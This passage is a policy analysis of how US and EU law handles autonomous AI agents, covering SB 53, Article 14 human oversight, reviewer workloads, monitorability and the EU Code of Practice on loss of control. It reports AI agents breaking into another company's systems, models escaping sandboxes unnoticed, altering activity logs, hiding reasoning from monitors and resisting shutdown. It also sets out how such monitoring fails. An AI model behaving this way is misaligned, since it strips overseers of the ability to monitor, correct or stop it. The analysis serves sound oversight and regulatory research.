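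Large developers must publish a safety framework and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

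The break-in at Hugging Face could fall outside both rules. The rule on loss of control doesn't apply if nobody was physically injured. The rule on deception would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI would have to judge first.

SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that varies "in its level of autonomy" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). But the duties it imposes depend on computing power, and some also depend on the developer's revenue. They don't become stricter as a model becomes more autonomous.

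New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53. An earlier version covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final version requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

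Evidence about California's law is also limited. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how often developers report losing control of a model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is public, but it began only in November.

### Whether "agent" can be a legal category

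Critics object that the meaning of "agent" is too unstable for a statute. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the term's absence from the AI Act as a deliberate choice, which saves legislators from rewriting definitions whenever engineers change their designs. Cohen's definition, for example, covers software that schedules a shipping company's fleet for a year, because it produces plans and prefers those that serve a long-term goal. Nobody expects such software to escape human control, yet only the capability threshold keeps it out of the ban.

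In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) apply the AI Act's main criterion for an AI system, the ability to "infer how to generate outputs", to real examples and find it vague. Since the EU already uses such a definition, it can hardly refuse to define agents because the term is vague, though vagueness is a reason to draft the definition carefully.

Autonomy is also a matter of degree, which makes any threshold somewhat arbitrary. *Mind The Gap* (2026) disputes that autonomy is a "level" at all, because agents work out their own steps as they go, and concludes that a developer can't foresee those steps. That conclusion is too strong. Nobody can predict every command an agent will type, but a company that gives it passwords can foresee that it will log into things. Vehicle and aviation regulators already sort automation into levels. A regulator could do the same for agents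 by asking how many actions they take without approval and whether anyone can undo those actions. But a customer can change the answers by clicking "allow", so any duties tied to the levels would have to change with the permissions.

A more serious worry is that companies will blame their AI agents for harm. Under ordinary agency law, people are less likely to be liable for an agent they don't control, so a company might escape liability by supervising its AI less. Kolt acknowledges this danger, and his test of who could have prevented the harm is meant to avoid it. Registering an agent to a legal person also keeps that person responsible, much as British law holds a firm responsible for a self-driving car's infractions. Neither approach requires making an AI agent a legal person, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) declines to recommend.

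Desai and Riedl (2026) prefer solving the problems in software to applying rules made for humans. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises their argument that the technical infrastructure between agents and developers already constrains agents, arguably more strongly than law constrains human agents. That is plausible for an agent that can act only through its provider's servers. But companies don't always build those constraints well, as OpenAI found, and a law could require them to build them well.

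Hacker and Holweg explain most clearly why the AI Act's functional definition already covers agents. An agent operates with some autonomy, infers what to do from its inputs and affects its surroundings. They count actions as outputs, although the Act's examples, such as predictions and decisions, don't include them. Some of the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on subliminal manipulation, also apply to a general-purpose agent whatever purpose its provider gave it.

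Hacker and Holweg only partly oppose agent-specific rules. They want distinct obligations for agents, with more attention to the software that coordinates several of them. They also argue that a general-purpose system isn't high-risk unless its provider specifically intends a high-risk use. This conflicts with paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines. If their reading is right, even an agent advertised for every kind of office work would avoid the high-risk duties.

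The definition of an AI system may therefore be good enough while the duties attached to it are not. Legislators could leave the definition alone and add duties for any AI system with certain permissions, such as permission to move money or run code on an internet-connected computer. They would have to keep the list of permissions up to date but would not need to define an agent.

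## Whether human oversight duties assume a passive system

One duty in the AI Act becomes stricter as a system becomes more autonomous. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the amended text.

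Gardhouse and colleagues still consider the Act's approach ill-suited to agents, because the makers of agents intend them to work largely without people. On this view, Article 14 suits a system that produces an answer and then waits. The office agent is a useful test case only if it also assigns work to staff according to their performance ratings, because otherwise it wouldn't be high-risk and its provider would have no duty under the article.

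### What each clause takes for granted

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable human overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for "unexpected performance". This assumes that what overseers can see reliably shows what the system is doing. The office agent leaves many commands, emails and log entries to inspect, but the reason for a strange login may lie 200 steps earlier. The agent's limitations also change whenever the customer connects a new tool.

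The next clause requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It applies particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. This clause most clearly assumes a passive system, because a person makes the decision after receiving the system's output. An agent may act without any human decision for the bias to affect. The nearest equivalent is an overseer who stops checking an agent after watching it work well for weeks.

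Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, which helps only if someone reads the output before it takes effect. A loan officer can interpret a credit score before acting on it, but when an AI agent sends an email, the output takes effect immediately.

Under the fourth clause, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They can disregard or override an output only if there is a pause before it takes effect, and they can reverse it only if its effect can be undone. The agent's owner can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't unsend a confidential email.

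Paragraph 5 requires such a pause for one use of AI. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law may exempt police and border authorities. Lawmakers could impose a similar delay on an agent's large payments.

Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This works only if someone notices the problem in time, the system responds to the command, and stopping is safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies incomplete. If it has handed parts of the job to other agents, those agents may keep running.

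The article imposes duties on the provider, so not all of these conditions are assumptions about the system. If an agent ignores its stop button, the provider has broken the rule, just as a carmaker breaks the rules on brakes if the brakes fail. Under *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The drafters would have had little reason to include that if they thought every system was passive.

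The recital isn't binding, and neither it nor the article explains how a provider could prove before sale that an agent will stop when stopping prevents it from finishing its task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes from such difficulties that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If that is right, the Act covers these agents, and providers may not lawfully sell them once the high-risk rules apply.

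### The customer's part

Providers can only design systems to allow oversight, which deployers then have to carry out. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

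Article 26 does not limit how many agents one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each check, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A provider could therefore do everything Article 14 requires and still sell to a company that assigns oversight to an office manager with no time for it. The provider could specify a staffing level in the instructions, but it would have to guess how busy the agent will be and what tools the customer will connect.

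The Act treats a bank's duty to monitor the system as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance requirements of financial law.

### How much one reviewer can check

Suppose the office agent takes 400 actions an hour, counting each email, payment, file change and command. One reviewer can give it 50 minutes of attention in that hour, or 3,000 seconds, which is 7.5 seconds per action. The share of actions the reviewer can check is 7.5 divided by the number of seconds each check takes.

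| Time per check | Checks per hour | Share of actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | 400 | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 100 | 25% |
| 2 minutes | 25 | 6% |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 2.5% |

In 7.5 seconds, the reviewer can see who received an email but can hardly work out why the agent sent it. If the same person oversees five such agents and spends two minutes on each check, they can review just over 1% of the agents' actions.

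At two minutes per check, the reviewer can make 25 checks an hour. One option is to approve selected actions in advance. For example, software could hold payments above €500, deletions and messages to new addresses until the reviewer agrees. Suppose it holds 20 actions an hour, including 80% of all harmful actions, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the harmful actions held. Approval would then prevent 56% of harmful actions. A more careful reviewer would raise that figure, but never above 80%, because the software lets the other 20% through.

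The other option is to check a random sample of actions afterwards. With 25 checks an hour, a particular harmful action has about a 6% chance of being reviewed, and about a 4% chance of being both reviewed and recognised as harmful. Sampling is therefore unlikely to catch a single disastrous payment, but it is much better at finding repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same kind of mistake 50 times, the reviewer has about an 89% chance of catching at least one. Sampling also covers kinds of action that nobody thought to hold.

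The reviewer could combine the two, with 20 approvals and five random checks an hour. A 40-hour week would yield 200 samples from the actions the software didn't hold. If all 200 were harmless, the calculation used to set aviation's testing hours would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1.5% of those actions were harmful. That could still mean nearly six harmful actions an hour, even if the reviewer judged every sample correctly.

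Both methods have trouble with harm that arises from a sequence of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is harmless by itself, but together they may leak confidential data. A reviewer who sees only the email could easily approve it. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that reviewers who have too much context to read under time pressure can end up approving actions without properly checking them. They want software to assess the whole sequence first and decide when to involve a person.

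*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that effective oversight of agents requires a recorded decision on every consequential action. In the discussion, Remy Wehrung objected that the more fundamental question is why an agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for recording such decisions, replied that outsiders can't check whether a permission is justified without seeing what the agent did with it. He recommended copying banks, which score every transaction for risk and send only a small fraction to a person.

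Scoring could make good use of the 25 checks only if the scores are accurate. Wehrung's approach leaves fewer actions to check, because every permission the owner withholds rules some out.

### What human reviewers miss

The assumption that a reviewer recognises 70% of harmful actions may be generous. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

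These were trained specialists who looked at one image at a time and were free to disregard the suggestion. A person checking the agent's emails would usually have less expertise and a less clearly defined task. Experience helped a good deal, which supports Article 26's competence requirement, but even the most experienced specialists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

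In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

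Most of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that advise officials, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, so human oversight already works badly for passive systems. Autonomous systems act faster and leave no pause before their actions take effect, but a law that made every agent wait for approval would still depend on reviewers who often accept the system's output.

Engineers and regulators in other fields estimate how quickly a person can respond. Boeing wrongly assumed that a 737 MAX pilot would respond within four seconds, and the UN's lane-keeping rules give a driver about ten. Article 14 sets no response time, though it would be easier to test whether an agent's provider had allowed for one than whether people can "effectively" oversee the agent.

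### Whether agents remain readable

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons towards those actions.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) used 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities to assess how oversight of AI is likely to change. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

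*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives the main figures from the institute's test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it managed only problems that would take about six. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss whatever the model works out without writing it down.

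In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer the institute didn't name, did so in 32% of attempts.

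The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test measured what models can do when told to escape, not how often they would try unprompted. It is still relevant to Article 14, because a reviewer who waits for alerts will see only what the monitor catches.

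Monitoring can also reduce the reasoning available for review. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of it when told that a monitor was watching. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to alter records of their activity. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Still, the logs that Article 26 requires customers to keep are much better evidence if the agent can't write to them.

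*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) explains part of the trend. The OpenAI researchers found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but the researchers conclude that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as models improve. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 14 with one model and fail to satisfy it after switching to a better one.

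The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Mills (2026) adds in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor. If so, a reviewer would have fewer harmful actions to find, but it would be harder to confirm that the number had fallen.

### Whether a stop command works

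In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), a study from the research organisation Palisade, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested whether models would allow a shutdown. They gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of runs.

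Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, thought conflicting instructions had confused the models. In their own tests, the models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. The Palisade study also found that wording made a large difference, though clearer instructions did not make every model comply.

The result is weak evidence that AI has a survival instinct, and the models date from 2025. But for Article 14, it hardly matters why the shutdown failed. A stop button that works by sending the agent a message may fail because of a badly worded instruction elsewhere. The models in the experiment also had access to the shutdown mechanism, which engineers can prevent.

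### How far the article can stretch

Defenders of Article 14 can point out that overseers need each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal article from In Principle, distinguishes between monitoring a specific automated process and keeping general command over a system. For example, a company using AI to decide pay rises might check only that the overall results stay within an agreed level of parity, without examining each decision. If general command is enough, the number of actions a system takes per hour matters much less.

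The wording allows this for some systems, but that reading is strained for the office agent. Overseers must be able to intervene "in any particular situation", and oversight has to match the system's autonomy, so a provider can hardly argue that its agent needs less oversight because it acts more independently. The flexibility is better suited to choosing the form of oversight than to reducing the amount.

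A better defence is that the stop mechanism can sit outside the model. The customer can cancel the agent's passwords, the bank can freeze its access and the provider can shut down the servers. None of this requires the agent's cooperation, so it largely answers the objection raised by the Palisade result. But stopping the agent doesn't recover a payment it has already made, and may not stop a program it has started on someone else's computer.

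Someone also has to know when to stop the agent. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's break-ins, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. An external switch is very reliable once someone decides to use it, but that decision depends on monitoring.

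Defenders can also reply that oversight may be automated. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger either automatic safeguards or human review. A monitor that freezes a suspicious payment and alerts the reviewer fits Article 14 easily. A monitor that clears nearly everything by itself is harder to defend, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons" and the person would mostly be overseeing the monitor. The provider would need to know how often the monitor misses something, especially if the monitor and the agent share blind spots.

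### What the draft standard adds

A technical standard could settle what counts as appropriate. The European standards bodies have drafted one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute DIN published in August 2026 for comment until 7 October. Once the EU lists the final version, providers can rely on it much as toy makers rely on toy standards.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) supports the defenders on several points. It lists headings on reaction time, overload and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently considered systems that act too fast for people to intervene. The draft covers retrospective review and intervention after an alert as well as continuous monitoring. It also has a heading on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it.

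The same list gives the critics some support. No heading mentions agents, or systems that evade monitoring or resist a stop command. The only heading on preventing the use of unreviewed outputs is for biometric identification, and Article 14 has the same limit. The draft is also "primarily intended" for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. It may therefore be less useful for the customer's part of oversight, although it includes conditions for measures that the customer carries out.

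For fast agents, the most important question is what a provider must do once it finds that nobody can intervene in time. Article 14 would effectively constrain these agents if the final standard required the provider to slow them down or restrict their permissions. But if the provider could just document the problem and arrange for someone to read the logs later, a compliant agent could still empty a bank account before anyone checked the logs.

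Providers can't yet rely on any listed standard for human oversight. The first standard listed for the AI Act, in October 2026, covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to human oversight with practical recommendations (AESIA, 2025). In November the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

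### Measuring oversight in use

Better evidence would help more than further argument about the wording. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A company could similarly test its oversight of an agent by planting harmless violations, such as a payment to a dummy account, among the agent's ordinary actions. It could then record how many violations the reviewer detected, how long detection took, how quickly the agent stopped and how many of the effects someone could undo.

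The company should repeat the test at different workloads. If reviewers caught most violations in time at 400 actions an hour, the defenders would have a strong case that Article 14 works for agents. If detection fell sharply above 50 actions an hour, regulators would have good reason to limit agents' speed or the number of agents per reviewer. The external switch needs a separate test, because catching a violation does little good if the IT department takes a day to cancel a password.

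*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a difficult choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. Providers could take on some of the work by running the tests with a few typical customers and publishing the results. Each customer would still need a smaller test of its own, since its tools and staff would differ. Testers can only plant the kinds of violations they have thought of, so a good result would be better evidence that overseers can catch careless agents than that they can catch agents that conceal what they do.

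## What the EU's systemic-risk rules require on loss of control

The AI Act's human oversight duties do not apply to an agent outside the high-risk class, and a seller can keep the office agent outside it by wording the brochure carefully. But the company that supplies the agent's model may have its own duties, however the agent is marketed. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of these risks.

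### How models entered a law about uses

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose, and to let the Commission work out the details later. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 instead proposed separate duties for the makers of "foundation models".

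In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December. All providers of these models would have duties on documentation and copyright, but only providers of the most advanced ones would have to deal with systemic risk. A code of practice would set out the details.

Some lawyers call the result inconsistent with the Act's risk-based design, because duties elsewhere in the Act mostly grow with the danger of a particular use. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so legislators based the provider's duties on the model's capability. The provider of a very capable model therefore has the same basic duties whether its customers only write birthday messages with it or let it run their computers.

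The inconsistency helps in regulating loss-of-control risk, because whether an agent can copy itself or get around its monitor depends on its abilities and access, neither of which affected the office agent's classification under the high-risk rules.

### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

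*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the definition of systemic risk "appears circular". The definition also depends on which abilities are specific to the most advanced models, and this changes over time. If ordinary models learn to copy themselves to outside servers, that ability will no longer be specific to the most advanced ones, and a provider could argue that the risk is no longer systemic even though more models pose it.

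A numerical threshold makes it easier to tell which models belong to the class. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Engineers estimate training computation at roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, since 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times as many.

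Computation is a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress requires it, but the July 2026 version of the Act still sets it at 10^25. Providers can also contest the presumption by using a model's capabilities to show that it presents no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

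The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, as well as its size, training data and number of users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also lists autonomy and access to tools, and on its help desk the Commission says these two factors "can be decisive in the designation".

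Access to tools can therefore change a model's legal class, though it could not change the office agent's class under the high-risk rules. But the model's customers usually decide which tools to connect. The Commission would have to learn of those connections and then find that they made a smaller model equivalent to the most advanced ones.

### What the Act itself requires

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties for these providers. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

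The article doesn't mention loss of control. The closest the Act comes is Recital 110, which lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that interfere with critical infrastructure. The recital also names autonomy and access to tools as influences on systemic risk.

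Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. A provider's legal duty to consider loss of control therefore rests on the words "possible systemic risks" in Article 55, read in light of the recital. A provider that ignored the subject would have trouble defending itself, but one that ran a single weak test might not, because the Act doesn't specify what a sufficient assessment contains.

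### The Code's procedure, step by step

The Code of Practice fills in much of what is missing. Its official text is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the procedure.

Before a company that has signed the Code releases the model that will run the office agent, it needs a framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The framework must include forecasts of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and review it at least once a year.

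The laboratory then identifies the risks. It has to search for risks itself, but it must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory has to assess loss of control even if it considers that risk speculative, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor see catastrophic misalignment.

The laboratory writes scenarios of how each risk could arise. In one, the office agent might learn from an email that the customer plans to replace it, then copy itself to a rented server.

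The next step is evaluation, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers should give the model the kind of tools it will have in use. They need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days suitable for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the laboratory has searched for evaluators and found none.

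The laboratory then estimates the probability and severity of harm, which it may express in figures or with a label such as "moderate". For loss of control it will probably use a label, because Stix and colleagues could estimate a cost for only 12 of their 40 scenarios, and probability is harder to estimate than cost.

The laboratory decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with risk tiers it has defined in its framework, adding a safety margin for test errors and safeguards that might fail. If the risk is too high, it must not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It can add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold or recall the model, and must then repeat the assessment.

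Finally, the laboratory sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour as well as its scores. The laboratory must also report, for example, whether the model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read, the trend that worries Britain's AI Security Institute. The laboratory generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

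### What counts as a source of the risk

Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of systemic risk under three headings: what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what access and circumstances let it act (its "affordances"). The lists cover all systemic risks, but many entries are directly relevant to loss of control.

| Type of source | Entries that bear on loss of control |
|---|---|
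| Capabilities | operating autonomously; planning over long periods; recognising an evaluation; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; using tools |
| Propensities | misalignment with human intent; disregard for legal duties; harmful resistance to having its goals changed; seeking power; colluding with other AI |
| Affordances and circumstances | access to tools, computing power or physical systems; little human oversight; weak security; interaction with other AI |

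The office agent's model would have many of these features, since it uses tools, works with little supervision and can reach a bank account. A provider must consider such features when it looks for risks, but need not test each one separately. Some of the terms would suit an employee better than a product, but testers can look for everything they describe in a model's behaviour.

The lists fit loss of control much better than Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements do, because they include misalignment as a source of risk. Later in the procedure, however, a provider must define its risk tiers by capability and only "may" include propensity. A provider could therefore follow this part of the Code while putting two equally capable models in the same tier, even if one misbehaved more often, as Gemini 3 Pro did compared with GPT-5.2.

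### What an assessment looks like

Google, which has signed the Code, began publishing its own Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, before the Code existed. The February 2025 version defines two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches level 1 if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without added safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. At level 2, Google cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

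Google DeepMind built 11 situational-awareness challenges and five stealth challenges to see how close its models were to either level. The situational-awareness challenges test whether a model can work out and use facts about how its developers are running it. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither level.

The assessment has a threshold, tests and a result, which are the main things the Code calls for. But "cannot rule out" is a judgement, and it depends largely on which challenges Google includes and how many a model has to solve before the company becomes concerned.

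Smaller companies can start from METR's template, *Safety and Security Framework*, which covers all four compulsory risks and has headings on safety margins and on reassessing a model after material changes. METR warns that nobody has reviewed the template for legal compliance with the Code. A company would also have to decide for itself where to put the limits, which is the hardest decision.

That decision can determine whether a model passes, as a sandbox test by Britain's AI Security Institute shows. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of attempts but in only about 16% of all runs, because it often refused to try. With a maximum acceptable rate of 20%, the model would fail if the provider counted attempts and pass if it counted runs.

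The Code gives a reviewer a good argument for counting attempts. Tiers must reflect capability, and testers must try to bring out everything a model can do, whereas a refusal mainly shows what the model is inclined to do. But the Code would still let the provider choose 60% as its limit if it could justify that figure. The model would then pass, even with a safety margin of ten percentage points.

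### Providers choose their own limits

The Code restricts that choice somewhat. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must also give the AI Office its full argument for why its limits keep the risk acceptable, although the public may see only a summary.

Much then depends on the word "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define partly by "best practice", meaning what providers of such models accept as best at the time. Weak limits count as best practice if the providers all accept them. Evaluations must meet the higher standard of the "state of the art", which includes research from outside the industry. A government institute that publishes a better escape test can therefore raise what every signatory has to do, but it has no such influence over the score that counts as a pass.

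A company can also avoid some of the work by comparing a new model with an older one. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a "safe reference model", even if it never went through the procedure, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then needs no outside evaluation if it scores no higher on quick benchmarks and has no known features that would materially raise the risk. This is sensible for a smaller version of an old model, but it is less reliable for loss of control, because a company could miss a change in the model's propensities that capability benchmarks don't measure.

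### Safeguards for agents are mostly optional

Signatories must adopt appropriate safety mitigations, but they can choose which ones. Samwald and colleagues offer eight examples, including filtering training data, monitoring outputs and releasing a model to a few vetted users first. One example is specific to agents and covers identifiers for models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Those measures would help trace the office agent after it logged into a supplier's computers but would do little to stop it from logging in.

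None of the examples limits an agent's permissions or provides a way to shut it down, although the Code defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to shut a model down. A provider could reasonably judge both measures "appropriate" and adopt them, but one that left them out could point out that the list never mentions them.

The security rules are firmer. Signatories must use sandboxes, or something that achieves the same result, to reduce the risk that a model will copy its own weights to an outside computer. This is probably the Code's most concrete protection against loss of control, but its purpose is to keep the weights in. An agent can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, while its own weights stay where they are.

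The whole security commitment also stops applying to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but less sense for an agent that might attack someone else's computers, because the stronger model's availability does not protect the victim.

The chapter covers models, but the office agent is a system, which further limits what the laboratory can do. The laboratory has to consider the tools it expects customers to connect, and must reassess the model if access to new tools undermines its case for safety. It can do this well for an agent it sells itself, but if another company builds the agent, the laboratory may never learn that a customer has clicked "allow" to give it access to a new tool.

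### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 early signatories, so the list has since shrunk. Euronews also reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

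The number of signatures is a poor measure of the Code's reach. Only a few companies have models advanced enough for the systemic-risk duties, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that others may also sign the safety chapter. For loss of control, OpenAI's signature matters far more than a dozen signatures from companies with small models.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't release it from Article 55. A provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

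By signing the Code, a company accepts that loss of control is a systemic risk and that it must set measurable tiers for it. A company that hasn't signed could dispute both, and the Commission would have to argue from Article 55 and a non-binding recital. Companies that doubt the risk therefore have a reason not to sign, although they give up the legal certainty that signing brings.

### The case against fixed tests

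The drafters considered a stricter approach, in which officials could have checked each commitment against fixed measures called key performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no such indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The drafters tightened the reporting commitments instead.

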